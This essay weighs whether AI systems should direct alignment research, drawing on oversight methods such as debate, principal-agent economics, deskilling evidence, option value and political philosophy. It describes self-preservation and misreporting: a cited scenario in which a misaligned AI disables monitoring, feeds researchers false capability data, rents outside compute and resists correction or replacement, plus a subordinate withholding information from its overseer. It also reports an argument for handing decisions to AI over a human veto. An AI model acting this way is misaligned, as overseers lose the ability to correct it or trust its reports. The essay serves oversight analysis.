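How well people can judge research depends on its kind, and Carlsmith distinguishes three. People can judge some work by whether a number improves. In what he calls normal science, people interpret experiments and can test their interpretations with further experiments, and he thinks they have a good record of telling strong work from weak. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it. Their record there is much poorer, and disagreements can last for centuries.

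Whether research is conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science on this definition because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Directing research is partly an empirical matter and partly a conceptual one. For example, whether an honesty test will work on newer models is an empirical question, but how much a working test would help make a far more capable system safe is, for now, a conceptual question. Carlsmith says that conceptual work helps with setting overall strategy and choosing between empirical projects.

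He is still cautiously optimistic, because he thinks empirical research can be automated first and then used to improve how conceptual research is evaluated. Thousands of automated experiments could show which oversight methods work, how AI behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, and what happens inside a model when it gives advice. Researchers can run these experiments at computer speed and have far better access to an AI model than biologists have to a cell.

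If this order is right, people have a reason to keep choosing research directions while AI does the experiments, at least until the experiments have produced better ways of judging an AI's choices. Carlsmith's optimism is also about AI that matches top human experts. He considers such AI much easier to evaluate than AI that far surpasses them, which would include an AI whose taste was much better than anyone's.

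### From checkable choices to uncheckable ones

One method Carlsmith hopes to improve is predicting how well an AI will do on tasks people can't check from how well it does on tasks they can. If people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well at level 3.

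A team could train an AI on research choices whose results arrive within a week, then test it on choices whose results take three months. Success would be some reason to trust it with choices whose results take years. That reason would be weaker if the longer projects differed in more than length, for instance if their value depended on what future AI systems turned out to be like.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from a training proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An AI that predicts these results well has learned how models behave on the tests, but it may have learned nothing about honesty if the tests don't measure it. To measure how well skill at the proxy transfers to the true task, researchers need a way to evaluate the true task, and they use the proxy because they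 lack one.

They also warn that AI's progress in other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, doesn't show that it will learn to do well on tasks where human feedback is systematically wrong. People can't define good writing, but they are fairly good at recognising it, so their feedback is a reliable guide for training. To show that success on such tasks will carry over to those where feedback is wrong, researchers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it or a better way of evaluating the true task.

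### Helping people to judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people evaluate AI. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Other methods break a hard question into easier ones and have people, or AI systems trained to imitate them, answer those.

Debate could be useful to the lead. Suppose one AI argues for funding project C and another argues against it. Their dispute may come down to one question, whether text from older models passes hidden tendencies to the team's own model. The team can test that in a week. The lead would then have checked the most important step in an argument she could never have put together herself.

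Carlsmith doubts that such methods always work when the evaluators have much less expertise than the researchers. A big team of average online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small questions and listened to AIs debate each one. Human experts might struggle in the same way to judge research by a much more capable AI.

Bowkis and colleagues add two objections specific to this kind of task. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far experimental results from one model apply to another. Breaking up the problem helps only if these questions are easier to judge than the original, and nobody yet knows how often they are. Second, the answers have to be combined. Debate works best when a conclusion follows step by step from its premises, so that one bad step is enough to reject it. But a case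 for a research portfolio rests on many uncertain estimates that may share a hidden assumption, as in the example of the ten studies, and existing methods don't handle that well.

Researchers can test these methods by giving non-experts questions that only experts can answer. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to use AI to reproduce recent results that the AI hasn't seen. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to try to catch them.

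Such tests could be adapted to research direction by giving newcomers old project proposals and seeing whether debate helps them pick out the ones that experts now know were worthwhile. If it did, that would be good evidence that AI can raise a newcomer's judgement to an expert's level. But a research lead deciding whether an AI's taste is better than any expert's would have to assume that debate also works at that higher level, where she has no expert answers to check the results against.

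## Whether direction can be taken back

The fourth premise is that people could find and undo the AI's bad choices, or that those choices would do less harm than keeping control would. A laboratory could add one sentence to its rules giving its research lead the right to end the AI's role at any time. But after the AI has directed the research for two years, she may no longer be able to use that right well.

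### The right to overrule and the ability to do it

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but only limited control over what they do.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her time, the boss can expect

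EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers the cases where the subordinate gets his way. The boss could reject his proposal, but she knows of no better project, and one picked blindly could be much worse. She does best to approve his, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. Her sign-off can therefore become nominal even if she isn't lazy and he isn't deceitful.

A better subordinate also gives the boss less reason to stay informed. The boss gains (1 − αe)B from knowing the projects' worth herself. That is 0.7B if e is 0.6 and α is 0.5, but only 0.145B, about a fifth as much, for an AI with e at 0.95 and α at 0.9. A sensible research lead would then spend much less time studying the options, and the AI would gain real authority without anyone changing the rules. But she has to rely on her own estimate of α, which depends on how well the AI's priorities match hers. If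 her estimate is too high, she stops checking and is unlikely to discover the error.

Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with more subordinates learns less about each one's projects, and that a boss with less time before a decision is more likely to approve whatever is proposed. An AI that proposes forty projects a day creates both conditions.

In this result, the boss approves only because a project that suits just the subordinate is still no worse for her than doing nothing. If some projects would do her real harm, she can refuse everything until he shows her evidence that rules those projects out, provided she can verify it. So a lead who suspects the AI of badly misaligned priorities can reject its proposals and stop the research, if the laboratory can do without it.

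Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like letting an AI direct research while people keep the right to take direction back. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can reverse his decision later, though reversal has drawbacks. She will do so only if the decision is bad enough to outweigh them. Whether people can take direction back therefore depends on how much they still know about the research and how serious the drawbacks of a reversal would be. The longer an AI is in charge, the more people's knowledge can decline and the drawbacks can grow.

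### Losing the skill of choosing

Some evidence that people get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

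Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. In a meta-analysis of twenty trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues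 suggest instead that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have got worse at finding adenomas. If so, the AI made up for about half of what the doctors had lost.

If the effect is real, it may have more to do with attention than with skill. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget so much. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite a study in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Rogelberg (2025) reports for Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the colonoscopy study, was surprised by the result and also partly blamed over-reliance. Attention should be easier to recover than lost knowledge. But regular practice doesn't seem to have protected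 the doctors, who still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period.

The analogy with research direction is weak. Spotting an adenoma is a visual task that a doctor repeats thousands of times, while a team may choose a new question once a month. Choosing a question also depends less on vigilance than on knowledge and argument, which may fade more slowly. Human taste in alignment research may also be poor enough that there is less to lose. But a hospital can notice when its adenoma detection rate falls by six points. Nobody keeps a comparable count of good research choices, so a team could lose as much skill as the doctors appeared to and have no way of knowing.

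A greater danger may be that new researchers never acquire the skill. The 19 doctors had already learned theirs, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning a task once they expect AI to take it over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely. A student who expects AI to be choosing alignment projects by 2030 has little reason to spend the next four years learning to choose them. In a field with only several hundred full-time researchers, a few years without new trainees could leave nobody to take over from the AI if its taste turned out to be disappointing.

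### Research that outgrows its readers

People who keep their skill still need to know what the AI has been doing. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much they would have to read. Ten thousand agents, each producing about a thousand tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about a hundred million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the fraction they could read would fall to about one millionth within four years.

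These figures overstate the problem for someone who only wants to direct the research. A laboratory head doesn't read every line of code the staff write, and most of the trillion tokens would be code and working notes. If the agents started a hundred projects a day, a few dozen people could read a page about each. But at this volume an AI would write those pages, and by choosing which one ten-thousandth of the work people see, it would have a large influence over which problems they notice.

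Lermen also expects people to stop checking carefully after the first few rounds of good results, as they do with other kinds of automation. If so, a long run of success would be harmful in one respect, because it would make the lead less watchful.

### Choices that later work depends on

Reversal also gets harder as research accumulates. Suppose the AI introduces a new score for honesty in its first month, and over the next two years the team uses it to select training methods, compare models and decide which projects to continue. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a measure chosen by AI would spread to all the research that optimises for it. When the lead finds the flaw, she can drop the score in an afternoon, but she then has to work out which of the two years' results she can still trust. She may reasonably keep a mediocre score that she would never have chosen rather than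 start again.

The AI's choices also affect its own replacement. If each generation of AI helps build and assess the next, a director that neglects one kind of safety test leaves its successor untested in that way. The lead could replace the first AI with the second and then find that it had inherited the same priority. Going back to an older model might avoid this, but that model would be less capable, and a laboratory under pressure from competitors would be reluctant to use it.

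### When nobody can take it back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible without any AI seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They are writing about whole societies. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. For instance, a government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers, who could refuse an order. If AI replaced these people, elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

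Kulveit and colleagues mention that similar arguments could apply to research, but they don't develop the point. A laboratory that needs human researchers has to employ people who understand its work and can object, refuse or resign. This check isn't written into any rule about research direction, and it disappears when the laboratory no longer needs those people. The lead might then still have her veto, but without the forty colleagues who would have told her when to use it.

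The least certain step is from lost influence to permanent loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for some years, people might have time to relearn what they had forgotten. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on economies, states and cultures failing together, so that none can rescue the others. A single laboratory whose staff can no longer direct research, however, can hire people who still can from another laboratory or a university. This fails only if the whole field hands direction to AI at about the same time.

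Lermen describes a more sudden failure. At present, a developer that finds a fault in a model can return to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. These remedies might no longer work on a misaligned system far more capable than people, which might misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement. In Lermen's illustrative scenario, such a system first disables the monitoring and feeds researchers false data that make its capabilities seem to grow more slowly than they do. It then gets money and rents computing power elsewhere, so shutting down one facility no longer stops it. According to Lermen, AI systems have already done each of these things in isolation, though the later stages need abilities that current models lack.

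This scenario involves an AI that seeks power, but an AI with misaligned research priorities may not seek it. An AI that merely overvalues project C, the removal of text written by older models, has no obvious reason to fight to keep its position. But it could still contribute to such a failure by spending the budget on project C instead of on the test that would have exposed a dangerous successor.

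### What waiting is worth

If ceding direction might be irreversible, a laboratory may do better to wait until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when waiting is right for a different decision, whether to develop natural land that nobody can restore afterwards and whose future value is uncertain. If better information is coming, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

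Suppose a laboratory is planning for two one-year periods, with invented numbers for the outcomes. Keeping human direction scores 0. Handing direction to the AI scores +10 a period if the AI's priorities are good, which the laboratory's lead thinks is 80% likely, and −30 a period if they are bad. Handing it over is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 a period on average. If the lead learns whether the priorities are good before the second period and is free to choose, she hands over direction only if they are, and that period is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 on average.

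| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cede now, irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cede now, undo it if the priorities prove bad | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait one period and learn which case holds | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If ceding direction is irreversible, waiting is worth 8 if the lead learns the AI's priorities in the meantime and 2 if the lead learns nothing, compared with 4 for ceding now. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if the lead would learn something by waiting. Even then, the advantage disappears if the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 4, for instance because safety work falls behind the building of more capable systems.

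The losses from delay matter less if the consequences last longer. Over ten periods, ceding irreversibly is worth 20 and waiting one period to learn is worth 72, so ceding immediately is better only if the delay loses more than 52. If the bad case scored below −40 a period, ceding irreversibly would have a negative value on average, and the lead shouldn't do it until she had better evidence. A failure like the one in Lermen's scenario would be much worse than that.

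The quasi-option value in the two-period example is 6, the value of waiting with information minus the value of waiting without it. The net advantage of waiting over ceding is 4, and it would be negative if delay caused large enough losses. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) traces a published disagreement to a confusion between these two quantities. Because they differ, someone can accept that information about the AI is valuable and still conclude that the laboratory should cede now.

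Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information people can get without acting from information they can get only by acting. Biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses without cutting the forest down, but an oil company may have to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil. The case for some action is stronger when people can get the information only by acting.

Laboratories can learn some things about an AI's priorities without handing over any research, for example by asking it to rank proposals that affect its own successors. Other priorities may show only when the AI has a real budget. If handing over a tenth of the research for one period were enough to reveal them, the trial would be worth 7.6, even if the laboratory could never take that tenth back, compared with 4 for handing over everything irreversibly and 2 for waiting and learning nothing. But a small trial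 might never include a choice like project C, the one the AI is wrong about.

The highest figure in the table, 10, belongs to ceding that people can undo, and it assumes that they always discover bad priorities and always manage to take direction back. Let r be the probability that they do both. Undoing the arrangement saves 30 in the 20% of cases where the priorities are bad, so ceding now is worth

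4 + 6r

If r is 0, ceding is worth 4, the same as if it were irreversible, even if the lead has a clear right to overrule. Ceding is as good as an informative wait only when r reaches two-thirds. Fading skill, unread research and a shrinking staff all lower r. Any loss from the reversal itself also makes ceding worth less. Even if r is 1, a reversal that loses 20 reduces the value of ceding from 10 to 6. If reversal would lose more than 30, the lead does better to leave the AI in place for the second period, even though she knows its priorities are bad.

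### Whether a corrigible AI would give direction back

Someone who favours ceding can reply that a well-designed AI would keep r high. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. If the lead asked to take direction back, a corrigible AI would hand over the budget, explain the projects under way and help her team relearn the job.

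This reply is strong, because the developer can still revert, retrain or pause a corrigible AI, and Lermen fears losing that ability. Corrigibility would also help with a problem that Aghion and Tirole identify, which is that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his boss's may withhold information from her, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. A corrigible AI would not have this motive, because it accepts being overruled.

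But r is the product of two probabilities, the chance that people notice bad priorities and the chance that they can then take direction back. Corrigibility could raise the second to 100% without changing the first. If people notice bad priorities only 20% of the time, r is 0.2 even with a perfectly corrigible AI. Ceding direction to that AI is then worth 5.2, less than the 8 from an informative wait.

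Suppose the AI that overvalues project C has directed the research for two years and has never resisted an instruction. A third of the budget now goes to removing old text. The AI would stop tomorrow if the lead asked, but the reports look good and nobody on the team has compared project C with the alternatives since the first year, so she has no reason to ask.

A more helpful AI might tell her that project C gets so much money because the AI values the result at 10, and ask whether she agrees. This would improve her chance of noticing the issue, perhaps by a lot. But the AI would have to choose which of its thousands of judgements to raise, using the priorities that are in doubt. It might not recognise that people could disagree with its view of old text. Even if it did ask, she would need to know enough about the alternatives to say that 10 is too high.

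The AI could also help people keep that knowledge by explaining its choices to new researchers and letting them choose some projects. A corrigible AI would presumably do this if someone asked. But people would have to ask while the research was going well, and accept slower progress to keep a skill they might never need.

They would also have to know that the AI is corrigible, but Lermen lists corrigibility among the properties that are hard to define and score. An AI that has accepted many small corrections might still resist one that would end its role, and they would have to check this again for each new model.

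A laboratory can at least test, before an emergency, whether its staff could direct the research themselves. It could take direction back for a month, much as the Polish centres switched their AI off on certain days, and see whether staff can explain the current projects, find weaknesses in them and choose the next ones. If they can't, the laboratory's right to overrule the AI gives it little protection.

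## Whether human direction matters for its own sake

The fifth premise is that having humans make the choices has no value in itself. If this is false, people could have reason to regret letting AI direct the research even when the research is no worse for it.

### Two histories

This thought experiment compares two histories of alignment research from 2027 to 2060. In the human-directed history, people choose the questions. They argue, some of them lose the argument, and they could have chosen differently. In the AI-directed history, they have ceded direction to an AI system. The questions happen to be the same in both, as are the experiments, their timing and their results, and AI systems end up equally safe. Does the AI-directed history lack anything?

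The AI in the example never fails, so it does no damage if people in the AI-directed history have forgotten how to choose and would be helpless without it. Anyone who still prefers the human-directed history must care about something besides safety, or else must be worrying about real AI systems instead of the one in the example. The second explanation is hard to rule out, so the intuition deserves some suspicion. A partial check is to replace the AI with a committee of twelve brilliant people whom nobody else can overrule. If the arrangement is still uncomfortable, the discomfort has little to do with a machine being in charge.

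Direction can't have more instrumental value for safety in one history than in the other, because the safety is the same. It might have final value, as many people think friendship does. Or it might have constitutive value, meaning value as a part of something that has final value. The slow movement of a sonata, for example, is part of performing the sonata rather than a means to it, so a pianist who skips it leaves something out however well the rest goes. Choosing research questions might similarly be part of a society's self-government.

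What the AI-directed history lacks also depends on how much the AI chose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People in both histories get safe AI, so the difference is who set the goals. But goals form a hierarchy, and people can lose control of lower-level goals while keeping control of higher ones. In the AI-directed history, people may have asked for safe AI, said what they would count as safe, and left only the research questions to the AI. They gave up much more if the AI also decided what counts as safe, even if they were pleased with the result.

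### Control as self-control

In a 2022 argument summarised by Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm contrasts self-control, which is usually good, with control over other people, which at its extreme is slavery. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, or as part of autonomy or dignity. If people use an AI system as an extension of their own agency, keeping control of it is a kind of self-control, and on Nyholm's view it may be good in itself. Organisations can have self-control too. A laboratory has more of it when its AI agents pursue the questions it set than when it learns from a usage chart what they are studying.

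This gives the human-directed history an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems. Someone who hires an accountant still controls their own affairs, and so does a laboratory that deliberately decides to let an AI choose its research questions. A laboratory does lose some control if it drifts, without anyone deciding to, into approving the AI's choices in name only. So the AI-directed history may involve no such loss, depending on whether people chose it deliberately and could still end it.

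The other half of Nyholm's argument could count against human direction. If an AI system were a person, controlling everything it worked on would be objectionable in itself. Few people think current systems are persons, but the possibility means that human control of AI doesn't have final value in every case. Chin and colleagues also report a reply from Vacek (2023), who thinks limited but considerable control over AI is desirable, though this doesn't settle which decisions people should keep.

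### When to follow a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one agent normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first's directives as binding than by deciding for herself what to do. Hershovitz (2003) explains and then criticises this thesis in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*.

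In Hershovitz's example, a sick man who knows nothing about medicine does better to follow a doctor's orders than to pick his own pills. A sick doctor who is too worried about her own illness to judge it well may also do better to follow a colleague who knows slightly less. By the same reasoning, an AI could have authority over a team of interpretability researchers without knowing more than they do, if the researchers' attachment to their field distorts their choices.

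A research lead who treats the AI's proposal as advice weighs it along with everything else she knows. If she accepts the AI as an authority in Raz's sense, she acts on its directive instead of on her own view of the reasons it was meant to take into account. Raz allows that a clearly mistaken directive may not be binding, so she could still refuse an absurd one.

Hershovitz also distinguishes authorities on what to believe, such as meteorologists, from authorities on what to do, such as police officers directing traffic. An AI that forecasts which projects will succeed is like the meteorologist. To be an authority on what to do, such as how to divide up the processors, it also needs the right priorities.

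If the first two premises of the argument for ceding are true, the normal justification thesis favours the AI. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) draws attention to two further requirements. One, from Raz's later work, is that a legitimate authority must be knowable to its subjects, which is close to the third premise. An AI with superb taste that nobody could verify would then have no authority. But Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work don't require people to believe that the authority is legitimate, and that Raz can't consistently keep both positions.

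The other requirement, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. Hershovitz gives Raz's examples of decisions that fail this test, choosing a career and choosing friends. A government might choose better careers for some people than they would, but it would still have no right to choose for them, because people partly create their own lives through such decisions.

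Research direction has a little of this character for the researchers themselves. Someone who has spent ten years on interpretability because she thinks it matters has made it part of her life, and she loses something if an AI reassigns her to honesty tests. But her claim covers only her own work, not the laboratory's computing power, and funders already turn down projects that people have built their careers on. Nobody defines their life by how a company splits its computing power, and the split matters mostly because of how it affects other people. On Raz's account, then, research direction is mostly like medicine, and whoever has better judgment should direct the research.

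### Being right and being in charge

The independence condition protects people's decisions about their own lives, but its implications for decisions they make together are less clear. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He thinks any justification for giving someone that right has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people seldom agree on who the moral experts are.

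Hershovitz makes a related objection, that Raz's normal justification thesis covers only the content of an authority's directives, not how the authority reached them. That is enough for a guitar teacher, because if the exercises work, it doesn't matter whether they come from a theory of education or from years of experience. But people care how governments decide, even when the decisions are good.

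Hershovitz gives several reasons for this besides the quality of the laws. Taking part lets people help to organise their own lives. Letting them take part also respects them as equals, since nobody can easily show that they know more than others about morality. Justice may also require sharing power, and people who have no say can become alienated. Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". Raz himself thinks participation is valuable enough to justify some loss in performance, though a smaller loss than Hershovitz would accept.

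Hershovitz also limits the claim, because a fair procedure that kept producing disasters could destroy the autonomy and respect that made it worth having. This limit matters a great deal for alignment research, where a serious failure might be such a disaster.

A research director seems more like a guitar teacher than a government, because a laboratory that studies honesty tests instead of interpretability gives no orders to anyone outside it. Hershovitz's argument is about authorities that people have a duty to obey, so it doesn't apply directly to research directors.

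*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) offers an argument that does apply, because it is about power, which can be exercised without commands. In Lazar's account, one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires, and exposing someone to risk counts as such an effect. Whoever decides which dangers to look for in AI systems affects the risks that everyone faces. An AI system may hold such power if it could act otherwise and isn't under anyone's effective control. Both conditions hold for the AI in the AI-directed history.

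Lazar argues that good ends aren't enough to justify power. The right people must also exercise it in the right way, for instance consistently and with a chance for those affected to contest it. Otherwise there is an objection on grounds of freedom, equality or collective self-determination. The good the power does might outweigh this objection but wouldn't remove it. On this view, the AI-directed history lacks something even though the AI chose well, because nobody authorized it to choose and the people whose safety depended on its choices couldn't contest them.

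### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* discusses cases structured much like the two histories, in which an AI reaches the same decision as a human expert would. It argues that a defendant facing life in prison is entitled to a decision from a person who understands what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka thinks an AI can't provide this, so even if its sentence is correct, the defendant doesn't get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents.

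Little of Susienka's argument carries over to research direction, because it depends on the duties that a judge owes to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. A research lead who reruns last year's honesty tests isn't making a decision about a particular person.

Susienka's second point applies better here, because it concerns the people who stop deciding. It draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people flourish partly by taking what he called "effective responsibility" for their society. If AI makes the decisions, people may stop seeing those decisions as their own and let their moral abilities decline. The two histories match in their research and safety, but the people in them could still differ in this way, because only those in the human-directed history have taken responsibility for a danger they created. That difference seems to matter, at least for the people who would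 have made the decisions.

Susienka doubts that people assigned to check an AI's decisions would often override it, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame. If so, their nominal sign-off preserves none of the value of human decision and is also unfair to them. Susienka accepts that leaving a decision to AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but claims that people lose something even then.

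### The case for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues the opposite in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. The essay is about high-stakes decisions in general, such as how to use the resources of space, and doesn't discuss who should direct alignment research.

According to the essay, future AI systems will probably make better decisions than people. They could be more virtuous, because developers can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. They could also be far more intelligent and decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

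Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to revise their values in response to moral argument instead of preserving today's values. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. The essay suggests that we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that we might treat conscious digital minds just as badly.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that letting people decide with AI advice would not be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People would therefore accept the corrections they minded least and reject the most important ones. The essay compares a human veto over a much wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

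The essay gives several replies to the worry that handing direction to AI would disenfranchise people. If human participation is important, a wise AI would know that and make room for it. A compromise could leave people in charge of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest. Most future minds may be digital, so keeping power with humans might exclude far more beings than it includes. Participation may also matter only for the results it produces. We already let representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, and we don't think people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop.

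Finally, Bentham's Bulldog replies that even if participation has value of its own, the stakes are too large for that value to decide the matter, because better decisions might benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

This last reply is the strongest, though it shows at most that there is no loss on balance, and it doesn't apply to the two histories, where the decisions are equally good. But for anyone who believes human direction has final value, it raises the fair question of how much. Suppose someone would let an AI direct alignment research if that cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, but not if it cut the risk only to 4.999%. That person values human direction for its own sake, but at less than one percentage point of catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how a reasonable person could value it much more than that, since the catastrophe could kill people who never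 had a say in the research either way.

The analogies are weaker. Citizens choose their representatives and can remove them, and children grow up to vote. These cases show that people can delegate decisions, but not that better judgment alone entitles someone to make them. Carlsen's opponents and spectators have no claim to a say in his moves, but people have some claim to a say in what affects their safety.

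The essay also sets conditions that make its argument hard to apply to alignment research. Under these conditions, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming before handing over most critical decisions. The systems should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and not want to lock in their current values. They should have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. But the evidence about scheming would have to come from alignment research. If an AI directed that research before people had this evidence, they would depend on the AI's choices for the evidence that they could trust it.

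Bentham's Bulldog leaves two ways around this. One is to hand over more control as the evidence improves, and a laboratory could treat a small research programme as one of the lower-stakes trials. The other is an exception for cases where not handing over is worse. Someone who thinks human-directed research is likely to fail could appeal to that exception, but they would be accepting a gamble that the essay's main argument is meant to avoid.

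### Which people choose

The description of the human-directed history doesn't specify which people choose the questions. In practice, the public has never voted on how much computing power should go to interpretability. A few companies and funders have most of the influence over the field, and the companies also build the systems the research is meant to make safe.

Lazar's objections therefore also apply to the present arrangement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that contact-tracing apps relied on to work properly on most phones, and it favoured privacy over helping public health authorities trace infections. Lazar thinks the decision wasn't theirs to make, even if they struck the right balance. A critic could say the same of a laboratory that decides for everyone which AI risks to study. If human direction is valuable because it is part of self-government,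 then direction by a dozen executives has little of that value, and little is lost by replacing them with an AI.

A defender of human direction can answer that executives are easier to hold to account than an AI. Legislators can regulate them, employees can resign, and courts can make them testify. But this suggests only that human direction could become more legitimate. It supports giving the public more influence over the research now, not leaving control with whoever happens to have it. Someone who appeals to self-government only when an AI is about to take over also needs to explain why they gave it so little weight before.

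Philip Kitcher's idea of well-ordered science, from *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), gives a standard that could apply to both. Kitcher imagines representatives of a society's different points of view who learn about the available lines of research and one another's needs, revise their preferences accordingly, and agree on which results they most want. Disinterested experts then estimate how likely each line of research is to deliver those results, and the representatives settle on an agenda within moral limits. Science is well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one they would choose.

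This procedure keeps forecasts separate from priorities, and an AI could serve as one of the experts. Informed representatives of the public might divide a laboratory's computing power much as its executives do, or very differently, so nobody knows whether today's agenda would pass.

But Kitcher doesn't require anyone to hold these deliberations, only that the agenda match what they would produce. A laboratory that chose the right projects because its chief executive found them interesting would pass, and so would an AI that chose the same projects. Since the two histories have the same agenda, they are equally well ordered. Kitcher's standard is therefore a good way to criticise laboratories and AI systems for choosing the wrong questions, but it gives no reason to think that people must do the choosing. To argue that they must, we need something like Lazar's claim that it matters who decides.

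### Choosing questions and choosing values

The case that human direction matters for its own sake is much stronger for choices about what to align AI systems to than for technical choices, such as how to test whether a model is honest. Choices about what to align them to include whether they should ever tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings, and whether they should obey a user when obeying would harm a stranger.

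Several of the arguments that barely applied to research questions apply well to these choices. Making them is closer to governing, because a rule built into a widely used AI system affects what millions of people can do. Lazar points out that developers who align a chatbot with human values are also using it to govern its users, for example when it refuses to make certain images. Nobody is obviously the expert, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about white lies. And if Hershovitz is right that letting people take part respects them as equals, leaving them out of a decision about shared values insults them more than leaving them out of one about experimental design.

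Suppose a country adopts a constitution written by a wise foreign power, and its citizens would have written the same text themselves. Many of them would still feel they had missed something important by not writing it. Far fewer would mind if the same foreigners had designed their sewers. Most alignment research is closer to designing sewers, but choosing values is closer to writing a constitution. The fifth premise is therefore nearly true of technical research questions and probably false of the choice of values.

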